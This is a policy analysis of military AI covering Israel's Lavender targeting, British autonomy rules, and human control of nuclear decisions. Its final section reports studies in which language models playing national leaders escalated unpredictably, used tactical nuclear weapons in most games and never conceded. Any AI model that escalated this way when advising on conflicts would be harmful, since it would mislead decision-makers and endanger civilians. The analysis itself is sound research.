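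One officer defended the practice by arguing that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and an army fighting tens of thousands of militants cannot investigate each of them for weeks. The argument is good when a rocket crew is about to fire, but much weaker for a junior member asleep at home, whom the army could usually have watched for another day, or at least long enough to confirm who was carrying the phone.

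A better defence is statistical. B. trusted the software more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and an exhausted or vengeful analyst could well be wrong more than 10 percent of the time. Nobody has published the error rate of human analysts under the same conditions, so the comparison remains open. The 90 percent figure also has limits. A random sample of 400 people, for example, would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, but only while the system stayed the same. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which brought in people who resembled known militants less closely. The sample also tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which includes civil servants as well as fighters.

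Woodcock and Rehak go further and conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. This seems too broad if it covers every way of using a similarity score. Analysts almost certainly violate the duty to verify if they use the score in place of the file, but not if the score prompts them to open the file. The military's own procedure makes the same distinction by forbidding analysts to rely solely on Lavender. If the officers are telling the truth, their practice therefore broke the IDF's stated rules and very likely the law.

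A commander may lawfully set a ceiling on civilian deaths above which subordinates must ask for permission, as long as someone still weighs the military advantage of each strike below it. One officer, A., said that nobody did this for junior targets and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. The IDF says its procedures do not allow strikes on whole categories of targets without individual assessments. Strike files showing what commanders knew and considered before they approved each attack would probably resolve this contradiction.

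### Whether the software or the rules were at fault

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions, because the Israeli military had not given outsiders access to its systems. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning.

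A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the air force bombs ten houses, each strike kills 20 bystanders (the higher limit the officers reported), and Lavender misidentifies one of the ten men. The strikes kill nine fighters and 201 civilians, counting the misidentified man. Perfect software would prevent the mistaken strike and save 21 people, but the other nine would still kill 180 civilians. Most of the harm in this example comes from the limit commanders chose. They also chose to attack people at home, to use unguided bombs and to lower the threshold when targets ran out.

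The software still affected how many strikes the army could carry out. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Ben Daniel's (2026) opinion article in the same magazine, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, centres its case against AI targeting on the number of strikes. It retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI removed this shortage and that examining attacks individually reveals little about the total harm once software supplies thousands of targets.

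Ben Daniel's argument about scale is convincing, but it does not show that AI was necessary for everything that followed. Commanders can adopt a permissive policy without software, although software can speed it up. In the first five days of the war, the military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 that the military attacked these to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population. The army had defined this category years earlier, and it did not authorise the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war.

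The officers also described more than automation bias, because they said the army had told them they did not need to check. Training them to be more sceptical would have made little difference while that instruction was in force. A person approved each target, so the process kept a human in the loop. American officials said the same of their strikes on Iran. The Israeli process would still fail the standard of the campaign group Article 36, because the officers did not have to know why Lavender had marked someone.

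### Pressure on suppliers and the dispute over *NAZA*

Foreign companies supply some of the computing that the Israeli military relies on. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites a report that lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM and Palantir among the firms whose services facilitated Israel's actions in Gaza. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. The decision enforced Microsoft's terms against mass surveillance but set no standard for how an analyst should check a target, and an army can move its data to another supplier.

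The best-known court cases over Gaza do not depend on the targeting software or require judges to decide how long an officer spent reviewing an entry in Lavender. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. In November 2024, judges of the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant over alleged crimes that include starving civilians as a method of warfare.

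The dispute over the approval process became public again in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender report, and Rachel Szor. The title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. The film uses testimony from people who took part to present the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional (Abraham and Szor, 2026). According to its website, 24 soldiers from intelligence and fire control appear in it. That is many more witnesses than in either of the earlier reports, but the film builds on Local Call's investigations, so it does not independently confirm them.

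Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that Israeli condemnation of the film *NAZA* came before almost anyone had seen it. The military published a more specific rebuttal on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported that the military denied that it had approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, let AI select targets or ignored the results of its strikes.

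In an article on its data systems, as updated later that month, the IDF answers "No" to the question of whether AI independently selects targets in Gaza. That may well be true even if B.'s account is accurate, because B. approved each target after checking that it was a man. The article does not state how long analysts must spend on a suggestion or how often they reject one.

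## United Kingdom: human involvement that depends on context

The British Ministry of Defence has published its main directive on military AI, whereas Israel's military only describes its targeting procedure. But the ministry has declined to define an autonomous weapon. Its standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", which means that the role a person must play depends on the system and how it is used.

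### How the definition moved

In 2017, *JDP 0-30.2*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones by how much the machine could understand. An automated system follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

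No weapon in 2017 could understand what its commander wanted, so even the radar-hunting Israeli Harpy would have counted as automated rather than autonomous. So would Phalanx, an automatic air-defence gun that Britain operates, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The ministry could therefore write that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It added that such systems did not yet exist and might never exist, so its promise did not restrict any existing weapon.

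The Ministry of Defence later withdrew this doctrine, and its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) shifted the test from the machine itself to human involvement. The ministry calls it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, whose defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. It says requiring real-time supervision in that case could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint".

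An annex repeats the 2017 promise about fully autonomous weapons, but the ministry now appears to use the term for any weapon that attacks without appropriate human involvement, however simple its software. That could include existing weapons, depending on what counts as appropriate.

In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the government's recognition that there should be limits on what machines do, but criticised the lack of detail. In September 2022 a peer asked what guidance officers would get on the phrase. The defence minister Baroness Goldie replied that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into practice.

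### Who answers for an AI system

Much of that guidance came in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive also known as JSP 936. The word "should" marks good practice, while "must" marks rules that ministry staff have to follow, although the directive specifies no penalty for breaking them. It covers weapons, decision-support tools, and software that recognises objects in surveillance footage. The American directive, by contrast, apparently does not cover software that ranks targets for headquarters staff.

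Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that all its AI projects have proper ethical checks. All the major organisations had done so by the time of a 2025 progress report, according to the UK Defence Journal. Each organisation's board must also send an annual statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

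Suppose the Army wants software that spots armoured vehicles in drone footage and suggests which ones to attack. The project team would have to do roughly the following:

1. Take legal advice at the start, and work out which tasks the software performs and which a person performs, so that people stay accountable for the effects.
2. Define the conditions in which the software is meant to work, such as open country in daylight, and test it at the edges of those conditions and beyond.
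3. Write down, for each context of use, where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the Army moves the software from open country to a town, it must examine both again.
4. Assess the effects on everyone concerned, including civilians and the people under attack, and get approval at the level the risk requires.
5. Monitor the software in service, test it again after retraining, and take it out of use if it behaves unacceptably.

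The level of approval depends on how likely and how serious the harm would be. The Army can approve a project with minor or moderate ethical risk by itself. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole ministry, and severe or critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

However, staff rate the risk that would remain if all safeguards worked as intended. A team that assumes an officer will catch the software's mistakes could therefore rate the project as moderate and keep the decision inside the Army. The Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender give good reason to doubt that assumption. The directive gives "special attention" to AI in kinetic effects, meaning physical attacks, but even these projects go to the ministry's AI policy unit only if the ethical risk is high enough. The American senior review, by contrast, normally applies to a munition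 that picks its own ground targets, however safe its designers think it is.

The directive does not list forbidden weapons. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and thinks staff could probably find an ethical way to deliver most concepts. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, nor does it set a minimum time for checking a target. Where AI supports risky decisions, a subject expert "should" check its output, so this important safeguard is only a recommendation. Britain's duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I applies separately.

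Staff must receive training and supervision until they are competent. User training must cover a system's limits, how far to trust it, and unusual cases when users must work another way. This is a sensible response to automation bias, but when the ministry issued the directive, it had not yet set competency profiles for any AI-specific role.

The ministry calls the directive in many ways an "ideal end state", and tells staff who cannot yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply. It promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No later edition is known to be public. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners that follows the directive. Outsiders can see who approves a severe risk, but not how the ministry decides which risks are severe. Part 2 of the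 directive, which contains the method for rating ethical risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI developers.

### The Lords ask for a definition

A House of Lords committee had examined the policy before the directive appeared. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that it heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. In December 2023 the committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution* records that the committee also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons.

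The committee argued that without a definition Britain could not make meaningful policy or take full part in international talks. It proposed to call a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and lethally attack targets without further action by its operator. This is close to the American definition and much broader than Britain's 2017 definition.

The government refused, arguing in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that existing law already prohibits the outcomes the committee feared. It also objected that the proposed definition is based on what a system could do, without accounting for the controls on it, so a ban might still cover a weapon that people had prevented from acting autonomously. Its main concern was that many people in the debate wanted to use any official definition as the starting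 point for a treaty against certain weapons, which the ministry called a threat to British defence interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

The American experience weakens the political argument, because the Pentagon has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 without having to accept a ban. The objection about controls is stronger, because a gun is less dangerous when its crew has locked its automatic mode than when that mode is switched on. But a state can use a definition to identify which weapons need closer scrutiny without deciding which ones to prohibit, as the United States does in its directive.

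Computer Weekly reported that when the Lords discussed the government's approach, some wanted much more caution and others wanted less restraint, to get ahead of adversaries.

Later in 2024, the ministry gave its engineers a usable definition of an autonomous system in JSP 936, though not of an autonomous weapon. Nine months earlier, it had told Parliament that it would not adopt a definition for weapons. The wording closely follows the 2017 doctrine but no longer requires the machine to understand intent. The machine only has to be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators" and of choosing how to reach the goal. A drone ordered to find and destroy a locomotive somewhere along a railway would probably qualify.

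### Whether the standard rules anything out

In its reply to the Lords, the Ministry of Defence said that human involvement means qualified people using their judgment to direct or limit a system at many points in its life, from design to the review after an attack. The context includes the purpose, the surroundings, the threat and the risks of the system's behaviour. A battle at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a "complex urban environment".

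This indicates where people should be more involved, but not how much involvement is enough. The table compares the old and new tests.

| Weapon | Fully autonomous in the 2017 sense? | Acceptable under the 2022 policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself | No, it follows fixed rules | Yes, it resembles the ministry's own example |
| Munition that hunts radars over open sea for 20 minutes | No, it matches stored signals | Probably, because people set its limits |
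| The same munition over a city | No | Unclear, though people would have to be more involved |
| Drone with no radio link that recognises and picks targets | Probably not, because it does not understand intent | Unclear, it depends on the limits set before launch |
| Weapon that attacks without any limits set by people | Only if it understands intent | No |

The campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in *Killing By Code*. That goes slightly too far, because the policy excludes the last weapon in the table, and JSP 936 would stop a project whose staff could not state where people are involved. But the only cases the policy clearly excludes are extreme ones, which few commanders would want anyway.

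A standard can vary with context and still be strict. The rule of proportionality, for example, sets no fixed limit on civilian deaths, but a court can find that a particular attack broke it. No such outside body judges whether the British standard has been met. Project staff, senior officials and sometimes ministers decide what human involvement is appropriate before a weapon enters service, and commanders decide what is appropriate when they use it.

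The ministry has an ethics panel with outside members, which in 2022 included Merel Ekelhof and Richard Moyes of Article 36. But the panel is only advisory, the second permanent secretary chairs it, and it played no part in writing the 2022 policy on autonomous weapons. The government later told the Lords that such weapons were within the panel's remit. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which the ministry sponsored, examines the standard but carries a warning that its content may not reflect ministry policy.

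As written, Britain's standard allows much of what Russia's does, since both governments count limits set before launch as human control. The main difference is that Britain has published an order requiring its staff to record what people do and who is responsible. Political control of its nuclear weapons is the only human role Britain has fixed regardless of context.

### The digital targeting web

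The standard will be harder to apply in the digital targeting web, a network planned in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. Drone Wars UK's *UK drones policy* explains that the network would connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". For example, a satellite might find a vehicle, software might suggest a target and a weapon, and a commander might then order a drone to attack. The aim is to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

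In July 2025 the ministry invited companies to develop AI for the "Decide" step of the Army's targeting, and it has since awarded contracts to 26 of them, Drone Wars UK found. The long-delayed Defence Investment Plan, published in 2026, describes a new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon that will support the digital targeting web, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The web remains unfinished. In November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* called it a strong concept whose success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus.

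The 2022 policy requires human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The web could also split these tasks among a sensor that identifies the target, software that helps select it and a separate missile that attacks it, so no single part would do all three. JSP 936 partly closes this gap because it covers decision-support software and requires staff to consider failures that spread from one connected AI system to another.

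Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions erode human oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong. If software cut the time to prepare a strike from an hour to five minutes, an officer could spend the other 55 minutes looking for civilians, or the Army could use them to prepare eleven more strikes. The British rules leave that choice to commanders, and the web is meant to make targeting faster.

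Faster targeting may also change which human is responsible. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends strong legal safeguards, but also changing how authority is delegated so that armies can operate quickly and at scale. Lower-ranking officers might then approve strikes. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether faster targeting was killing more civilians or fewer, even if staff monitored the software's performance as JSP 936 requires.

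### The human as legal agent

On 31 August 2026 the British delegation told the Geneva talks that "it is not the system that exercises legal agency, it is the human", and made the same point about judgment, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In the British view, people make the legal judgments, and states control their systems so that those people can respect the law. Britain therefore supported wording that combined "control and human judgment", though it did not join the states that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

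This correctly describes the law, which places duties on people and states, and it stops a commander from blaming the software. But it is equally true of a weapon that nobody supervises, and the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was also exercising human judgment. It therefore does not establish how much the responsible person must know before an attack.

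In the targeting web, "the human" could be the analyst who chose the training data, the officer who set the search area or the commander who approved the strike. JSP 936 spreads responsibility across all of them, but requires staff to name who is ultimately responsible for each context of use. An investigator could start from that record after an unlawful strike, though the directive does not require the ministry to publish it.

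## Nuclear weapons and escalation: who decides

The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom have all promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Israel, which does not acknowledge having any, has made no such promise. The four governments are closer to agreeing that a human must decide when the weapons are nuclear than they are for any other use of force. But a nuclear decision has several stages, and their promises cover different ones.

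### Where AI can enter the decision

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less. A government that wants to respond before the missiles land has to complete five stages in that time, and AI could contribute to each.

1. Warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track the missiles. Software could pick out a launch sooner than a person.
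2. Assessment. Officers judge whether the attack is real, who launched it and what it will hit. Software could combine the data and estimate the odds of a false alarm.
3. Options. Military staff offer the leader a set of responses. Software could draft them, predict the enemy's reaction and rank them.
4. The order. The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
5. Transmission and launch. Officers authenticate the order and pass it to the crews, who fire. Software could do all of this.

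The best-known false alarm shows why the early stages of a launch decision matter. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch, so a rule that only requires a human to give the launch order would allow a government to replace him with software.

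AI could also make the early stages safer. If software identified a false alarm in one minute instead of five, the leader would have four more minutes to think. But no country with a missile-warning network has ever come under nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test the software on simulations.

### What each promise covers

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the wording of governments' commitments to human control over nuclear use. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action in a joint paper submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the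 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

"Informing" is the most important word in both texts because it extends the promise of human control to warning, assessment and options. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Congress used different wording again in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects human control well at the last stage, since a person must act before a weapon is launched, but it does not mention the information the president relies on.

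| Stage | US review and joint paper, 2022 | US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Covered if critical to the decision | Not covered | Not covered |
| Assessment | Covered if critical | Not covered | Not covered |
| Options | Covered if critical | Not covered | Not covered |
| Order | Assumes that a leader decides | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |
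| Transmission and launch | Covered if critical | Covered | Unclear |

In its national report for the May 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration restated the American promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new text omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which was in the 2022 version, so it may be a weaker promise even though it sounds stronger. The 2022 wording implied a person at every critical step, whereas a single officer who briefs the president could satisfy the 2026 wording. The drafters may have meant only to shorten the sentence, and nothing public suggests that the Pentagon has removed anyone from the warning system.

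Even the 2022 wording lets the government decide which actions are critical. The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from the Pentagon's 2012 policy, under which an operator selects and authorises specific targets. That definition fits a missile crew, but not an analyst who reads radar data and authorises nothing. The Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets counted as being in the loop, and an officer who reads a computer's assessment aloud to the president might too.

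The Senate's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is closer to the Biden-Xi statement, so the act would make the narrow version of the promise law and leave the broader version as policy.

Britain also made its own promise in its 2022 defence AI strategy, which says that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" excludes control by generals as well as by machines. However, each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who opened one would be following a human political decision, but the prime minister may have made it years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why. Britain therefore accepts human judgment made in advance even for nuclear weapons, as it does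 for conventional ones.

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That purpose is consistent with the Communist Party's worry about losing control of its own forces. The promise will matter more if China changes its nuclear posture. China has traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, which leaves its leaders time to think, but the Pentagon reports that it is building the satellites and radars to launch on warning, before the attack lands.

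Governments have struggled to turn these promises into a shared rule. The United States included the language of the 2022 joint paper in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but removed it from the version that other states endorsed that November. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, the United States and Britain endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" with nearly the same language, but China did not.

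In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Neither had withdrawn its own promise, so they probably objected to other states defining what the promise requires.

### Russia and the Perimeter system

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that it always gives human judgment a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, under the strict watch of its top political and military leaders. The Arms Control Association quotes this from an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording is weak evidence. On conventional weapons, by contrast, Russia's position is that each state may choose its own form of control.

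A "decisive role" for people still allows a lot of automation, as in the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. The best public description comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile forces officer who worked on the system, and David Hoffman retells it in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

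The leadership would first activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and seismic shocks, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

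By this account, Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it. The system therefore relied on people to activate it and to launch the command rockets, while machines handled much of the assessment and transmission in between. The officers in the bunker would have had almost no independent information, and refusing to launch would have meant disbelieving every instrument they had.

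A serious argument for Perimeter is that it gives leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If they know that retaliation will follow in any case, they can wait to see whether the missiles are real. That benefit depends on the sensors working and on the leaders trusting them.

Much less is known about the system's current state. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who replied that he had moved two submarines. Neither remark shows whether the crew is still there or whether Russia has added modern AI. No good public evidence supports claims that Perimeter is now fully automatic or assurances that it hasn't changed.

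### What Israel's silence means

Experts generally believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it has about 90 warheads. Israel neither confirms nor denies having them and has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's collection has statements by seven nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, but none by Israel.

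Israel's silence is poor evidence about how it would make a nuclear decision. A government cannot promise to keep humans in control of weapons that it does not admit to owning, and Israel's policy of ambiguity is decades older than the debate about AI. Israel could support a general principle that no state should let AI decide on nuclear use without acknowledging an arsenal of its own. Until it does, outsiders have no Israeli commitment to interpret or check.

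### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The Lima statement was not a treaty, and according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Both already thought it wise to keep humans in control, and they negotiated when and where to say so. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, and according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), it did not arise from a fear that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

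A promise that requires a state to give up nothing can still be useful, because officials who oppose a future automation project can cite their own leader's statement. It does less to reassure a rival in a crisis, because the rival cannot verify that the promise is still being kept.

The 2026 contacts on AI started from a different concern. In May, American and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a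 memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The American and Chinese versions of the text, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely match, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

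Suppose a Chinese drone boat fires on an American ship because its software misread a manoeuvre. A Chinese officer could use the AI channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the Americans might not believe this, since a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same. A call may also go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The planned military memorandum might help more than the AI channel, because it concerns the people who would handle such a clash.

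Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
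- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The broadest version covers every military decision that uses AI. Taken literally, it would forbid a munition that chooses which radar to attack, unless the person who launched it counts as involved. The other two versions apply only to major actions, and no government is likely to start a war without human involvement. The American campaign against Iran would easily have met that condition, regardless of AI's role in choosing targets.

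By contrast, the Chinese account does not mention military decisions or present human control over AI as a joint commitment. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

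*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described, and that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may have accurately described a private conversation, or Xi may equally have repeated China's standard line about human control, which Bessent mistook for assent to something more specific. Either way, the Lima statement of 2024 remains the clearest shared text, although it is narrower than what Bessent described and an earlier American president agreed to it.

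### Delegating a response in a crisis

Most plausible routes to nuclear war begin with a conventional clash, where neither government promises that a person will approve each shot. American commanders have a standing right and duty to defend their units, and a ship's automatic guns fire on their behalf when a missile approaches. Directive 3000.09 exempts such defences from the senior review. Shooting down a missile is unlikely to start a war by itself, but the danger grows when the automatic response hits the attacker, for example the launcher on the enemy's coast.

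The American nuclear strategy writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that hypersonic and stealthy missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an AI system that detects an attack and directs a response decided in advance. The US military leadership has rejected this. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help commanders make nuclear decisions faster but must never make those decisions itself.

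Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but giving the decision to a machine is a dangerous way to solve it. A president can also gain time by making missiles and command posts harder to destroy, because forces that will survive an attack do not have to fire before it lands.

Chinese strategists have tended to be confident that leaders can manage escalation. Burgess Laird's *War Control* (2017), a study of Chinese military writings for the American think tank CNAS, found a strong belief that careful planning can control a crisis, and much less discussion of how wars escalate by accident. Some strategists are more cautious about AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts worried about unreliable systems, poor data and vulnerable networks. Xie's September 2026 article in PLA Daily also warned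 that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict.

The United States and China could therefore misread each other even if neither wanted to fight. An American captain might fire in self-defence under authority that every American captain has, and a Chinese officer used to tighter political control might assume that Washington had ordered the shot. Autonomous weapons increase this risk because the other side cannot tell whether a leader or a captain ordered the shot or a program triggered it.

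### What people did in wargames

A wargame can show how people reason when they have a certain technology, though it cannot predict a war. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team could launch cyberattacks on the enemy's nuclear command and whether its own command was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but some gave launch authority to subordinates in advance or automated it, so that an attack on the command network could not disarm them.

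That result suggests that leaders who promise human control may sincerely want to make the decision themselves and still delegate it once they fear losing contact with their forces. The Soviet leadership built Perimeter for much the same reason.

A RAND team led by Yuna Huh Wong examined conventional forces in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its game, set in a future Asia where several militaries had autonomous systems, players switched weapons to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. A single game shows that this can happen, but not how often.

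There is also evidence that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that experts retaliated less when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. This is consistent with events in 2019, when Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. But the benefit comes from having no crew on board, so a remotely piloted drone provides it just as well as an autonomous one.

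### What language models did

Researchers have also put language models in the role of leaders, though the early experiments are now mostly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. All five models they tried, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

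*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and OpenAI models of the time handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the experts but could be more aggressive. When the researchers told a model to simulate a team's discussion, the simulated members agreed with each other far too easily. The models' choices also did not differ significantly when the instructions described the players as pacifists rather than as aggressive sociopaths. A staff that used such a model to predict how a particular enemy leader would react could therefore have been badly misled.

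Models also differ in how much escalation they recommend. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven also showed some bias by country, and often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Two headquarters using models from different suppliers could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

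The most detailed recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

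At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to concede or withdraw. Threats provoked counter-threats more often than compliance.

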